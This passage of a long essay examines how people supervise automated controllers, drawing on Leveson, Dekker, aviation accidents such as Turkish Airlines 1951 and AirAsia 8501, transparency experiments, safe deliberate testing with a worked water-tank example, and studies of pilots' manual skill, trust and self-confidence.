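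According to Albright's *Case Study Turkish Airlines 1951*, two other crews had caught the same fault when this aircraft went into "retard" mode on two flights in the previous 48 hours. Each time, the pilots noticed the label, the falling speed and the raised nose, and disconnected the autothrottle. So the signals were sufficient for some crews, although they would have been easier to notice if those pilots had not been expecting to slow down.

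The crew of Flight 1951 were also going through the landing checklist during the last 30 seconds. Dekker photographed how the airline's pilots read it. They use an A4 card, which blocks their view of the speed display when they hold it in front of the controls.

A clearer mode label would help only if pilots looked at it, and they often don't. Dekker cites an eye-tracking study by Mumaw and colleagues that recorded whether pilots looked at a new mode during the ten seconds when a box highlights it. The pilots didn't look during 45 per cent of the automatic changes they expected and 62 per cent of the unexpected ones. Ten seconds after the box had gone, they had still not looked at 40 per cent of the unexpected changes. In another study of 512 mode changes on 12 flights, the crews never checked the display for about two changes in five. These results fit the A320 pilots' reports that they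 look where they expect a change.

### Why alarms are a poor substitute for watching

Alarms can attract an operator's attention when a quiet display does not, and Leveson considers them particularly important for rare events. But she warns against designs that encourage "management by exception", in which the operator waits for an alarm before acting and so misses early signs and trends.

Her example is the tone that warns pilots as they approach a selected altitude. A US government study of thousands of voluntary reports of near accidents recommended disabling it on all but a few long flights. Crews had begun to wait for the tone and pay less attention to their altitude, which made them more likely to fly past the selected altitude instead of levelling off. They rarely overshot in bad weather, when they were most attentive.

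A supervisor who waits for the tank's alarm learns nothing about the leak for 10.6 hours, and then learns only that the level is low. Raising the alarm limit from 0.90 to 0.97 metres would give only about 70 more minutes of warning, because the controller holds the level steady for the first eight hours. If the level normally varies by a few centimetres, the higher limit would also cause false alarms. After enough of these, people stop believing the alarm, a reaction Leveson calls the "incredulity response".

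Too many alarms can also hide the order of events. At hearings on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a shift supervisor testified that the control room never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. During the accident there were more than 100, with little indication of which had come first. The computer printouts that might have shown the sequence were running hours late, and at one point the printer jammed.

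Even a single alarm can be uninformative. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses, had a message that meant the dose was either too high or too low. Operators could press a key to continue, up to five times. In a launch control system that NASA designed, an operator could turn off alarms temporarily, but the display did not show that they were off. Someone starting the next shift could have taken the silence to mean that all was well.

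### Showing the physics of the process

An alarm can warn only of conditions that somebody thought to include. Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed ecological interface design to help operators deal with faults that nobody foresaw. They proposed displaying the purposes of the process and the physical constraints on it, so that such a fault would be visible as a broken constraint. For the tank, the purpose is to supply the plant with water by means of the pipes, valve and tank, and the constraint is that water does not appear or disappear.

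The earlier formula for the tank's level, rearranged, expresses that constraint as a mass balance:

inflow − flow to plant = rise in level / 0.06

A designer could draw the inflow and the flow to the plant as two horizontal bars, one above the other, and join their ends with a line. The line is vertical when the flows are equal and leans when the inflow is greater, at an angle that shows how fast the level should be rising. A second line beside it shows how fast the level reading is changing. In a sound tank with good sensors, the two lines are parallel.

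At hour 2 of the leak, the bars show 5 litres a minute flowing in and 4 flowing out, so the level should be rising by 0.06 metres an hour. The level reading is steady, so the lines don't match. If each flow meter can be off by 0.2 litres a minute, the balance could be off by 0.4 even without a leak. The leak would exceed that after 48 minutes, nearly ten hours before the level alarm.

The broken balance reveals that something is wrong but does not identify it. A drifting level sensor can have the same effect, and so can a faulty flow meter. A second balance based on the glass tube narrows the possibilities:

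| Fault | Balance using the level sensor | Balance using the glass tube |
|---|---|---|
| Leak of 1 L/min | Broken | Broken |
| Level sensor drifting down by 0.06 m/h | Broken | Holds |
| Inflow meter reading 1 L/min too high | Broken | Broken |

The position of the inlet valve would distinguish the leak from the faulty meter. With the leak, the valve is open further than usual, but with the faulty meter it is in its normal position.

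Every term in the balance needs a measurement. Without a meter on the pipe to the plant, a designer could not draw this display, and a supervisor could not tell a leak from an increase in demand. The balance also does not show the controller's mode or next action, so it mainly supports the model of the process.

In *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, Lau, Jamieson and colleagues say that many laboratory studies have found benefits from ecological displays, but that the nuclear industry had not widely adopted them, partly because few studies resembled actual plant work. The physical argument for these displays is sound for any fault that breaks a relation between measured variables, but it is less certain how much practising operators gain from seeing the break.

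### Experiments on transparency

In this field, transparency means displaying the automated controller's state, reasons, assumptions and next actions. *The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency* treats the two 737 MAX crashes as a catastrophic failure of transparency. The crashes show how dangerous a hidden controller can be, but experiments are needed to find out how much more information helps and whether it can do harm.

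*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed nuclear operators, which gave conflicting results. In the first two, the automation controlled individual components. The more transparent designs showed its activity beside those components on the process displays, provided detailed displays of the controllers, and added spoken messages about what the automation was doing. In the third, the automation carried out a cold start-up of the whole plant, and two extra displays showed its current step, its alerts, and its past and planned actions.

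| Measure | Component automation | Plant-wide automation |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | No difference in the first experiment; better in the second when messages gave what had failed and why | No difference |
| Workload | Lower | No difference |
| Performance | Faster responses to upsets; more deviations detected; more goals achieved | Goals unaffected; fewer deviations detected and fewer checks made |

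Operators had more information about the controller but noticed fewer deviations in the plant. Reading about the automation may have taken time they would otherwise have spent checking the process. If so, a display can improve a supervisor's model of the controller while making their model of the process worse.

The experiments do not establish this, because the third differed from the others in two ways. Its automation did more by itself, and the information about the automation was on separate displays instead of beside the components. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution in applying the principle to automation that acts as an agent, but the layout could equally explain the third experiment's result. An experiment could test this by giving operators the same plant-wide automation and comparing the two layouts.

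Research in other fields is also mixed. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments, including the nuclear ones. More than half of the 17 concerned military tasks, such as supervising drones.

Situation awareness either improved with transparency or did not change in the nine of 17 studies that measured it, though they measured it in different ways. One study found an improvement when it tested what people knew, but not when it asked them to rate their own awareness. The reviewers suggest that such ratings may measure confidence instead.

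Workload rose in only two studies, one in which people's eyes rested longer on the displays and one in which they had more text to read. The other studies that reported workload found no difference or a reduction, so a moderate amount of extra information does not seem to overload people, at least in experiments.

The effect of transparency on performance depended on the task. When people judged plans proposed by the automation, transparency helped them accept good plans and reject bad ones, although in one study they took longer to respond. It also helped some people who could intervene, for instance by starting a drone's evasive manoeuvre sooner. There was little evidence that it helped people who could only monitor. In their review, van de Merwe and colleagues therefore limit their favourable conclusion to people who respond to proposals or who supervise and can intervene.

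Twelve of the 17 experiments used participants who were not experts in the task, often students. The experiments generally added information in layers, such as the plan, then the reasons, then the predicted outcome with its uncertainty. A better result with all three layers does not show that the last would help on its own. The research therefore gives designers limited guidance on which entries to keep in the tank's display if they don't all fit.

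A later review gives less reason to think that simply adding data helps. In *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) examined 52 papers from *Human Factors*, found in a February 2023 search. They report that people tend not to examine data from automation thoroughly and do not always interpret it correctly.

### Predictions and advice

A predictor display shows what the process will do if a trend continues or if the supervisor takes a particular action. It saves people from calculating, but the prediction depends on a model that may be wrong. At hour 2, a predictor that treats the tank's leak as fixed at 1 litre a minute would show a steady level indefinitely. One that projects the leak's growth forward would show the inflow reaching its limit at hour 8 and the alarm sounding at hour 10.6. A supervisor could not tell why the forecasts differ unless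 the screen also showed the model's assumptions.

Leveson worries that when the predictions are usually right, people may stop making their own and comparing the two. She argues that if designers really can calculate every future state accurately, they should automate the task. If they can't, she recommends that decision aids help only on request and that people not use them routinely. People who do use them routinely will lack the practice to make decisions in an emergency or to recognise a bad decision by the automation.

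Leveson cites no study in support of the request-only rule, but there is evidence for the concern behind it, that people stop checking reliable automation. Dekker quotes research for the British aviation regulator in which people detected automation failures poorly when the automation was consistently reliable, even after a catastrophic failure. They monitored efficiently when its reliability varied, and training did not significantly change either result. The research did not test whether having to ask for help would make people check more. The maritime students who had to enter values to get a diagnosis did better than those who received it automatically, but they were taking part in the diagnosis as well as asking for it.

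The rule also has a weakness, because people ask for help when they suspect a problem, and masking removes the grounds for suspicion. A supervisor looking at a steady level has no reason to request a prediction, and the crew of Flight 1951 would have had no reason to ask about their autothrottle during the 70 seconds when it seemed to be doing what they wanted. It may be better to keep basic relations such as the mass balance always visible and give recommendations only on request. An experimenter could test this by giving two groups the same fallible aid, always on for one and available on request for the other, and counting how many of its errors each group caught.

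For now, the review's finding on proposals gives more support to showing the reasons for a recommendation, so that people can reject a bad one. Even that can make the supervisor's task too easy. Leveson mentions psychological research suggesting that people remember information better when they have to work out its meaning. A display that needs almost no thought may suit someone who must react in seconds, but it may teach that person less about the process over months.

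## Why supervisors need to experiment, and how they can do it safely

Designers choose what a display will show, usually before anyone has run the plant. Once it is running, supervisors can learn more by opening a valve a little further than usual, or giving the automation an unfamiliar command, and comparing the result with what they expected. Leveson, drawing heavily on Rasmussen, argues that supervisors have to experiment like this to keep their models accurate. This conclusion is awkward for a safety engineer because some experiments go wrong.

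### Three versions of one plant

Leveson begins with a diagram that separates the designer's model of a plant, the operator's model and the actual system. The designer's model comes first and describes ideals and averages. For example, a designer may assume an average closing time for a valve, but real valves take slightly more or less. Construction introduces further differences, and the plant keeps changing as parts wear and people modify it.

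The operator's model comes partly from training and written procedures, which are based on the designer's model, and partly from experience with the actual system. When the plant changes, operators may notice long before anyone revises the procedures. Following the procedures can then be a mistake, and Leveson counts it among the major mistakes of the operators at Three Mile Island.

The designers of one fully automated plant assumed that the robots would rarely need attention, so they left out the usual raised walkways and warning sounds and expected people to switch off the whole plant before going in. But the robots needed help several times a shift. Switching everything off was so costly that workers got into the habit of entering while the machines were running, and eventually someone died. The workers knew better than the designers how often the robots broke down, but they could not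 tell from this how close they could safely get.

The case for experimentation has four steps:

1. The plant differs from the designer's model and keeps changing.
2. Procedures and training lag behind the changes.
3. Routine operation reveals little about the plant's limits.
4. Supervisors therefore have to test their models, and some of the tests will cross a limit.

The third step, which Leveson does not state outright, is that ordinary work does not show people where the limits are. The argument depends on this step because people would otherwise have no reason to look for the limits. The level in the leaking water tank, for example, stayed at 1.00 metre for eight hours while the controller used up its spare capacity.

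The last part of the fourth step is less well supported. Leveson writes that to learn where the boundaries of safe behaviour are, "occasionally they must be crossed". That is plausible for manual skills, where people learn how fast is too fast by sometimes going too fast. But a supervisor who sees the tank's inflow rise from 5 to 6 to 7 litres a minute can work out when it will reach 8 without waiting for it to happen. People have to cross a limit to find it only when nothing measurable changes as they approach it, or when the model they use to extrapolate is wrong.

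### Errors as experiments

Rasmussen's view that many errors are failed experiments follows from the same argument. In Leveson's account, these experiments take place in an "unkind" environment, where people cannot correct the effects of their actions before the consequences become unacceptable. In a kinder environment, the same act would be a lesson, or even a clever solution.

Leveson describes such an experiment as a control loop. The supervisor forms a hypothesis from the process model, acts to test it, and uses the feedback to revise both the hypothesis and the model. A supervisor who suspects a valve is sticking might close it slightly and watch the flow. An investigator who reads about the adjustment after an accident may see it as a blunder.

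The description suits mistakes better than slips. Psychologists call an error a mistake when the person intends the wrong thing, and a slip when the person intends the right thing but does something else. A mistake often rests on a hypothesis that turned out to be false. An operator who accidentally presses the button beside the right one was not testing a hypothesis, although the slip may still teach the operator something about the panel.

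People can also fail by not experimenting. Leveson recounts an incident in which an air traffic controller came on shift, gave an aircraft an instruction and got no reply. The controller assumed that the pilots had already switched to the next sector's radio frequency. The colleague she relieved had not mentioned the aircraft in his briefing, and the next sector's controller, who was supposed to call if an aircraft failed to check in, did not call. All of this was consistent with her assumption, but also with the aircraft having lost contact with the ground, which is what had happened. She could have found out which was true by calling the next controller.

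Leveson warns that people with a provisional diagnosis tend to pay too much attention to evidence that confirms it. A useful test is therefore one whose result would differ if the diagnosis were wrong.

### Is experimentation the "only way"?

Leveson says that experimentation is the "only way" for an operator to find out that the system has changed. This is too strong if an experiment means acting on a system to learn about it, because an engineer who replaces a pump can tell the operators. In her diagram, however, operators continually test their models against reality, which could include looking at a gauge and being surprised. If that counts as an experiment, the claim is hard to dispute, but it gives operators no reason to do more than watch.

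Such notices cover only changes that somebody has recognised. Nobody could have warned the nuclear operators about their freezing alarm screens, because nobody had considered how the new equipment would fail. Notices do not cover gradual wear either. They are most useful for deliberate changes to an automated controller, such as a new version of its software.

A notice can also arrive when the supervisor needs it. In *Improving Driver Engagement During L2 Automation*, Pradhan, Crossman and Sypniewski tested this with seven people in a driving simulator. The car steered and controlled its own speed, but the driver had to stay ready to take over. On one drive, a display on the windscreen described each upcoming situation and how the automation would behave in it. On the other, drivers got only warnings for looking away from the road for too long.

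With the descriptions, drivers rated their awareness of the situations at 6.5 on average, against 4.8 without them. The higher ratings are hardly surprising, because drivers were asked how aware they had been of each situation before it occurred, and the display had just announced it. In the seconds before a takeover, they watched the road 77 per cent of the time with the descriptions and 58 per cent without. But while the automation was on, they looked away from the road 60 per cent of the time with the descriptions and 52 per cent without. The study was a pilot, and it did not test what drivers would do if a description were wrong.

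Incident reports let people learn from experiments that others have survived. A report from either of the crews who had recently disconnected the autothrottle on the Turkish Airlines 737 might have warned the crew who crashed it at Amsterdam. Reports work well when many people operate nearly identical machines, but they are less useful in a one-of-a-kind chemical plant.

### What drivers learn from ordinary use

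Another option is to wait, since ordinary use brings disturbances that people may learn from without deliberate tests. Several experiments have tracked this learning in drivers using adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed but slows the car to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead.

Beggiato and Krems (2013), in *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control*, selected 51 people from 396 applicants and divided them into three matched groups. One group read a realistic description of the system that included all its potential failures. The second read an idealised description with no failures, and the third read an incorrect one that included problems the system did not have. Everyone then drove with the same system in a simulator three times over six weeks.

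The drivers' models converged on a realistic view of what the system could do, even in the groups that had started with bad information. This supports Leveson's view that experience corrects a model. But the researchers had built failures into the route, so the drivers met them without having to provoke any.

*Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, Beggiato's thesis on this research, reports that the idealised description raised trust and acceptance at first, but both fell steadily as drivers ran into limits they had not been told about. The thesis concludes that trial and error without accompanying information is not enough to build stable trust in the system.

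In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues had fifteen drivers new to adaptive cruise control (ACC) read the owner's manual and then drive a real car on the same route ten times. Learning levelled off after about five drives. Limits that the drivers had read about but not experienced tended to drop out of their mental models, a finding that is particularly relevant to supervisors of reliable automation.

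This is direct evidence for the third step of the argument, and it goes further than Leveson does, because it shows that supervisors can lose correct knowledge of limits during routine operation as well as fail to gain it. The sample was small, though, and drivers who leave a limit out of a questionnaire may still remember it on the road.

Knowledge of this kind seems to affect what people do. Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, exposed 26 drivers, some regular users of the system, to a failure. The users' mental models influenced their reactions, but their trust in the system did not. Their models also became more accurate with experience. This is a reason to let drivers experience important failures somewhere safe, though it doesn't justify provoking them on a public road.

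### Why a well-controlled tank reveals so little

In control theory, identification means working out how a process behaves from records of its inputs and outputs. A small calculation with the water tank shows why this is harder while an automated controller is operating.

Suppose that every ten minutes somebody records two numbers. One is the deviation, the height of the water above or below the setpoint in centimetres. The other is the correction, the amount by which the controller has changed its inflow command from the usual 4 litres a minute. The process follows this rule:

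next deviation = *a* × deviation + *b* × correction + disturbance

Here *a* is the share of a deviation that would remain after ten minutes if nobody corrected it, and *b* is the rise in level, in centimetres, for each litre a minute of correction over those ten minutes. In a sound tank both are 1, because an extra centimetre of water stays, and 1 litre a minute for ten minutes adds 10 litres, which raises the level by a centimetre over 1 square metre.

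The controller has a rule too. Suppose it is:

correction = −0.5 × deviation

Putting the second rule into the first gives:

next deviation = (*a* − 0.5 × *b*) × deviation + disturbance

The supervisor can therefore work out *a* − 0.5 × *b* from the records, but not *a* and *b* separately. For the sound tank this value is 0.5. A second tank might have a partly blocked inlet valve that delivers only half of each correction, so that *b* is 0.5. If this tank also drains faster when it is fuller, so that a quarter of any deviation disappears by itself, *a* is 0.75 and the value is again 0.5. Given the same disturbances, the two tanks would produce identical records of level and command, so the supervisor could not tell them apart by studying the records for longer.

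Waiting for a natural disturbance does not help here. A jump in demand lowers both levels equally, and the controller responds to both in the same way. The correction always changes together with the deviation, so the supervisor cannot separate their effects using the records.

A deliberate disturbance breaks that link. With the level at its setpoint, the supervisor adds 2 litres a minute to the command for ten minutes. The level rises by 2 centimetres in the sound tank but by only 1 in the other. A supervisor who may have to control the tank by hand needs to know this, because every adjustment to the second tank will have half the expected effect.

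The two tanks' records match exactly only because the controller follows one simple, fixed rule. If an engineer doubled the strength of its response, the value would be 0 for the sound tank and 0.25 for the other, so the records would differ. More complicated rules can also leave evidence of the difference. But good control keeps deviations small, so ordinary sensor noise may hide that evidence.

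### Closing both valves for ten minutes

The supervisor of the leaking tank can run a simpler test. At hour 2 the level sensor reads a steady 1.00 metre and the inflow is 5 litres a minute, up from 4. Suppose this tank has no meter on the pipe to the plant. The tank may be leaking 1 litre a minute, the plant may be drawing 5 litres a minute instead of 4, or the level sensor may be drifting down by 0.06 metres an hour.

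The supervisor warns the plant, puts the controller in manual, closes the inlet and the outlet, and waits for ten minutes.

| Explanation | Level sensor | Glass tube |
|---|---|---|
| Leak of 1 L/min | Falls 1 cm | Falls 1 cm |
| Higher demand from the plant | Steady | Steady |
| Sensor drifting down by 0.06 m/h | Falls 1 cm | Steady |

With the outlet closed, demand from the plant can no longer affect the level, but a leak still can. Each of the three explanations now predicts a different pair of readings, although they all looked the same while the controller was running.

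The supervisor needs the glass tube because a leak and sensor drift both make the sensor's reading fall by 1 centimetre, and waiting longer would not distinguish them. A supervisor without a tube would need another reference, such as an overflow pipe at a known height. They could fill the tank until water reached the pipe, then check whether the sensor's reading matched that height.

The test has other weak points. If the inlet valve does not close completely, water seeping in could offset the leak. The test would also miss a leak beyond the outlet valve. A longer test can detect smaller leaks, but it leaves the plant without water for longer. Someone who can read the tube to 2 millimetres can detect a leak of 0.2 litres a minute in ten minutes and a smaller one in half an hour.

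The supervisor can work out the worst result in advance. If the level is steady with 5 litres a minute coming in, the leak cannot be larger than 5 litres a minute, so ten minutes with the valves closed will lower the level by at most 5 centimetres. At worst, the level will fall to 0.95 metres, which is still above the alarm at 0.90, and the supervisor can end the test by opening the valves.

Tests like this suit the process better than its controller. Even a controller with three modes, ten ranges of water level and five possible actions has 150 combinations to try, and the dangerous one may be as rare as the one at Bangalore. If the controller has written rules, it is faster and safer to search them by computer, as Rushby did. Experiments are more useful when there are no written rules to search, which is one reason to probe an AI system after an update.

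### Two flights

On 28 December 2014, the crew of an Indonesia AirAsia A320 flying from Surabaya to Singapore received repeated warnings of a fault in the system that limits the rudder's movement. Indonesian investigators traced the fault to a cracked solder joint. After each of the first three warnings, the crew used buttons to switch two flight computers off and on, as the procedure required. The investigators concluded from the flight data that somebody in the cockpit responded to the fourth warning by pulling the circuit breakers for both computers, which cut their power.

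The autopilot and autothrust disconnected, and the flight controls lost some of their protections. The rudder moved slightly and the aircraft rolled to the left. It had banked 54 degrees by the time a pilot responded, about nine seconds later. The aircraft then climbed steeply, stalled and fell into the sea. All 162 people on board died.

Three days earlier, the captain had seen an engineer reset the same circuit breakers on the ground. Leveson describes how people solve problems by trying what worked in a similar case, and notes that they may not be able to tell beforehand that it no longer applies. An aircraft on the ground does not roll when its computers lose power. The engineer had therefore worked in what Rasmussen calls a kind environment, but the crew repeated the reset in flight, where the environment was unkind.

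The second case looks less like problem-solving. On 14 October 2004, two Pinnacle Airlines pilots were flying an empty regional jet from Little Rock to Minneapolis. They had planned to cruise at 33,000 feet but climbed to 41,000, the highest altitude allowed for that type of jet. One of them told air traffic control that they had no passengers and had decided to have a little fun.

The pilots had the autopilot hold a fixed rate of climb, and it did so even as the airspeed fell. The aircraft stalled at the top of the climb, and both engines stopped. During the descent, the pilots did not fly fast enough to keep the engine cores turning. They could not restart either engine, and both died in the crash.

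The NTSB blamed the pilots' unprofessional behaviour, poor airmanship and handling of the emergency. That judgement is hard to fault, since nobody needed to know how an empty jet would handle at its maximum altitude. But the NTSB also found that the flight manuals did not make clear how important it was to keep a minimum speed so that the engine cores kept turning. The pilots may have thought they could undo the climb by descending. Whether a test can be undone is also a fact about the process, and the person running the test can be wrong about it.

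### What makes a test safe

Rasmussen called a system error tolerant if people can observe their errors in time and reverse them before the consequences become unacceptable. Deliberate tests need the same two properties, which combine into one condition:

time to notice + time to respond + time for the response to work < time until harm

The valve test easily meets this condition. The supervisor is already watching the level, and opening the valves takes seconds, while a leak of 5 litres a minute would take 20 minutes to bring the water down to the alarm level. On the AirAsia flight, the nine seconds before anyone responded used up most of the margin. The Pinnacle pilots had plenty of time during the climb, and their instruments showed the airspeed falling, but after the engines stopped they needed a response that the manuals had not made clear.

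A test should also be limited so that even its worst result is acceptable. Leveson's advice to take critical steps one at a time helps, because it lets the person check the assumptions behind each step before going on. Cutting power to one of the A320's two computers would have left the other working. Weapon commands commonly follow the same principle, with separate steps to arm, aim and fire.

The bound must account for the surroundings. Leveson notes that even the lowest-ranking sailor on an aircraft carrier can abort a landing, because there is usually little traffic nearby and going around again is almost always safe. At a busy city airport, pilots who aborted a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from another runway. Similarly, closing the tank's outlet does not harm the tank but could ruin a batch in the plant if the supervisor gave no warning.

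If supervisors cannot get the information they need, Leveson expects them to experiment whether or not the rules allow it. She therefore recommends giving them a safe way to test their ideas instead of just forbidding dangerous experiments. A simple example is the test button on a smoke detector. The tank's controller could similarly run a valve test on request and stop it if the level falls by more than 5 centimetres. This approach suits questions that supervisors need to answer to do their jobs, but a prohibition is enough for a stunt like the climb to 41,000 feet.

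### Moving the experiment to a simulator

Some tests, such as stalling an airliner full of passengers to learn how it recovers, cannot meet these conditions on the real system. A simulator removes the harm and lets people repeat the test, stop it halfway or try the wrong response on purpose. Pilots can also use simulators to practise flying by hand. During ordinary work, a predictor display can make experiments safe if it lets supervisors try out a command before committing to it. At Bangalore, such a display could have shown that selecting a lower altitude would idle the engines.

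A simulator can mislead because it contains its designer's model. Leveson warns that a planning tool may rest on the same false assumptions that caused the problem. If the tank's simulator does not include a leak, closing both simulated valves will always leave the level steady, and a supervisor who trusts the result will become more confident without learning whether the real tank leaks. In May 2019, after both 737 MAX crashes, Boeing acknowledged that its simulator software for the aircraft had failed to reproduce some flight conditions.

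A simulator can run the same software as the real controller, so the supervisor can learn the controller's modes and rules from it almost exactly. But it only approximates the process, and the approximation gets worse as the real plant ages. Supervisors can explore the automation in a simulator with some confidence, but they need the actual plant to find out how its valves have changed with age.

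Engineers can check the simulated process by feeding it last week's commands and comparing its levels with the recorded ones. A mismatch means either the simulator is wrong or the plant has changed. A match is weaker evidence if the controller was running all week, because both the sound tank and the one with the blocked valve would have passed. The comparison is more informative if the records include a deliberate test.

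## Manual practice, skill and self-confidence

A supervisor who takes over from a failed controller must understand the process and be able and willing to run it. This is partly why Leveson recommends manual involvement, meaning regular work in which the supervisor controls the process with less automation or none.

Suppose the water tank's controller fails two hours into the slow leak. The supervisor first has to switch to manual, which takes some confidence that they can do better than the machine. They then need hand skill to adjust the valve without making the level swing, and thinking skill to work out that the tank now needs 5 litres a minute instead of 4 and to plan for the leak to grow. Leveson expects skill and confidence to decline together in people who only observe, but studies of airline pilots suggest that hand skills, thinking skills and confidence can change independently.

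### Which skills people forget

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) starts from a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly by instruments, kept them from flying for four months, and then tested them. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at recalling the steps of a procedure, keeping track of their position, doing mental arithmetic and recognising abnormal situations.

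The usual explanation is that people can practise a movement until they no longer have to think about it, and such skills resist forgetting. To follow a procedure, they must retrieve the right fact at the right moment, and Bainbridge had already argued that rarely used knowledge is harder to retrieve. According to Casner and colleagues, American rules reflect this difference. A pilot without passengers may fly by looking out of the window after almost two years without flying, but the limit is six months for flying by instruments.

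Automation leaves operators only partly inactive. Airline pilots still work in the cockpit, and many airlines let them occasionally switch off some of the automation. They are also supposed to follow what it does, for instance by roughly calculating for themselves where the descent should begin. If they actually do this, their thinking skills might survive even though a computer navigates.

### Sixteen pilots in a 747 simulator

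Casner and colleagues tested this with 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. The pilots flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach (the climb away from a runway after abandoning a landing) with different amounts of automation. A copilot working for the researchers did what the pilots asked but offered no advice.

To test hand skills, Casner and colleagues had 16 pilots steer by hand, first with the flight director showing them which way to steer and then without it. Only two said they ever practised without the flight director, yet the pilots mostly stayed on course and on the correct slope. Oddly, during the missed approach, pilots strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases with the flight director and in only 2 of 32 without it. The researchers describe the pilots' hand skills as rusty but largely intact.

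The pilots then had to navigate without the flight management computer, using older radio beacons. All of them had trained with beacons, but none had practised recently. Fifteen could tune the radio and 15 could fly to the beacon, so they still knew how to work the equipment. They had trouble later, when they had to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next. Only one pilot made no errors. Seven missed the point at which they should have abandoned the landing, six flew the wrong heading afterwards and three descended below the minimum altitude.

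In the last test, the researchers secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument faults and introduced three faults of their own.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Heading indicator wrong | 15 of 16 | 10 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 15 of 16 |

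Pilots found it easier to notice a fault than to respond to it. Twelve pilots followed the lagging altimeter until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, including all five who never looked at another altimeter. With false airspeed readings, 15 pilots slowed until the stall warning shook the control column. Fourteen of the 16 responded to the first warning by lowering the nose, but only five added power. Eight of them later triggered the warning at least four times, so a correct diagnosis did not always lead to a quick recovery.

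The researchers also asked the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Casner and colleagues take this as a sign that pilots keep their thinking skills if they follow what the automation is doing and lose them if they don't. With 16 pilots, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. It may also be that people prone to distraction navigate badly whether or not they have spent years flying with automation.

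The researchers tested each pilot only once, so the study shows that some skills were weak, but their decline can only be inferred. Nobody measured how well these pilots navigated by beacon 20 years earlier, and no comparison group had spent those years without a flight computer. The difference between the skills is harder to dismiss. The pilots had learned both to fly without a flight director and to navigate by beacon well, and they hardly ever did either any more, yet they were much better at flying without a flight director.

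### Recent practice and total experience

Hand skills can also suffer from lack of practice when the task is harder or the measurement finer. For the doctoral thesis *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, Ebbatson (2009) had about 50 airline pilots fly a simulator by hand with unequal thrust on the two sides. Pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the previous month held their speed more steadily on the way to the runway. The correlation between recent practice and unsteadiness of speed was −0.436 after allowing for total flying hours, so recent practice was associated with about a fifth of the variation in steadiness. Total hours did not correlate significantly with any measure of performance. Hours flown by hand over a whole career were associated with smoother use of the controls in parts of the flight, but not with holding course or speed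 more accurately.

The thesis tested many correlations, and some would reach significance by chance. Pilots who fly well by hand may also choose to do it more often, which would produce the same pattern even if no skill had faded. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) partly addresses this second problem by comparing pilots by the kind of flying their jobs involved, since long-haul pilots make few landings a month whether or not they like flying by hand. Among 126 randomly selected airline pilots flying an approach by hand, the long-haul pilots were less accurate than the short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience or time since flight school. Long-haul and short-haul crews also differ in other ways, including the aircraft they fly, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of practice.

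These results suggest weaker hand skills than Casner and colleagues found, probably because the standards differ. Casner and colleagues counted an altitude error only if it exceeded 300 feet. A pilot whose speed wanders by a few knots would have passed their test and scored badly on Ebbatson's, so the same pilot's skills could be called "mostly intact" in one study and "degraded" in the other.

In Ebbatson's interviews, expert pilots said that they flew a large jet by predicting how it would respond, because it reacts too slowly for them to correct each error as it appears. If so, flying by hand exercises the pilot's model of the aircraft as well as the muscles. A pilot with a poor model has to give more attention to steering and has less left for the airspeed.

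### Trust, self-confidence and the decision to take over

A supervisor who still has the skill may not use it. John Lee and Neville Moray used a simulated juice pasteurisation plant to study how people choose between automatic and manual control. Operators could run parts of the plant themselves or leave them to automatic controllers. The equipment sometimes developed faults, and the operators rated how much they trusted the automation.

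In their first paper, from 1992, Lee and Moray modelled how trust rose and fell with the plant's performance and its faults. They concluded that trust could not explain the choice of control without something else, and proposed self-confidence, the operators' belief in their own ability to run the plant by hand. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a dissertation with four experiments on the plant, collected ratings of both. Lee and Moray published the main result under the same title in 1994:

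- trust greater than self-confidence: operators tend to use the automation
- self-confidence greater than trust: operators tend to control the plant by hand

Pak, McLaughlin and Baldwin (2016) summarise the second half of the rule in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, saying that such people will often forgo the automation.

The rule doesn't include the supervisor's actual ability. Suppose two supervisors could run the water tank by hand equally well, but one does so every week and the other hasn't for a year. Each rates trust and confidence out of 10, and then the controller starts to behave strangely.

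| Supervisor | Self-confidence | Trust before the fault | Trust after the fault | Prediction after the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practises every week | 7 | 9 | 5 | Takes over |
| No practice for a year | 4 | 9 | 5 | Leaves the automation on |

Suppose two supervisors have seen the same fault and lost the same amount of trust in the controller. One leaves the failing controller in charge, wrongly believing that it will still do better than they would. Better displays would not help this supervisor much, since they already know the controller is faulty. They need an accurate idea of their own ability, which they can get by running the tank manually.

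By the same rule, a supervisor with more confidence than skill will take over too readily, like the one who switched the leaking tank to manual and set the inflow to its old value. This may be the more common problem among pilots. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?* describes a study in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation. They performed every manoeuvre below the standard for an American airline pilot's licence, but believed they were still highly skilled.

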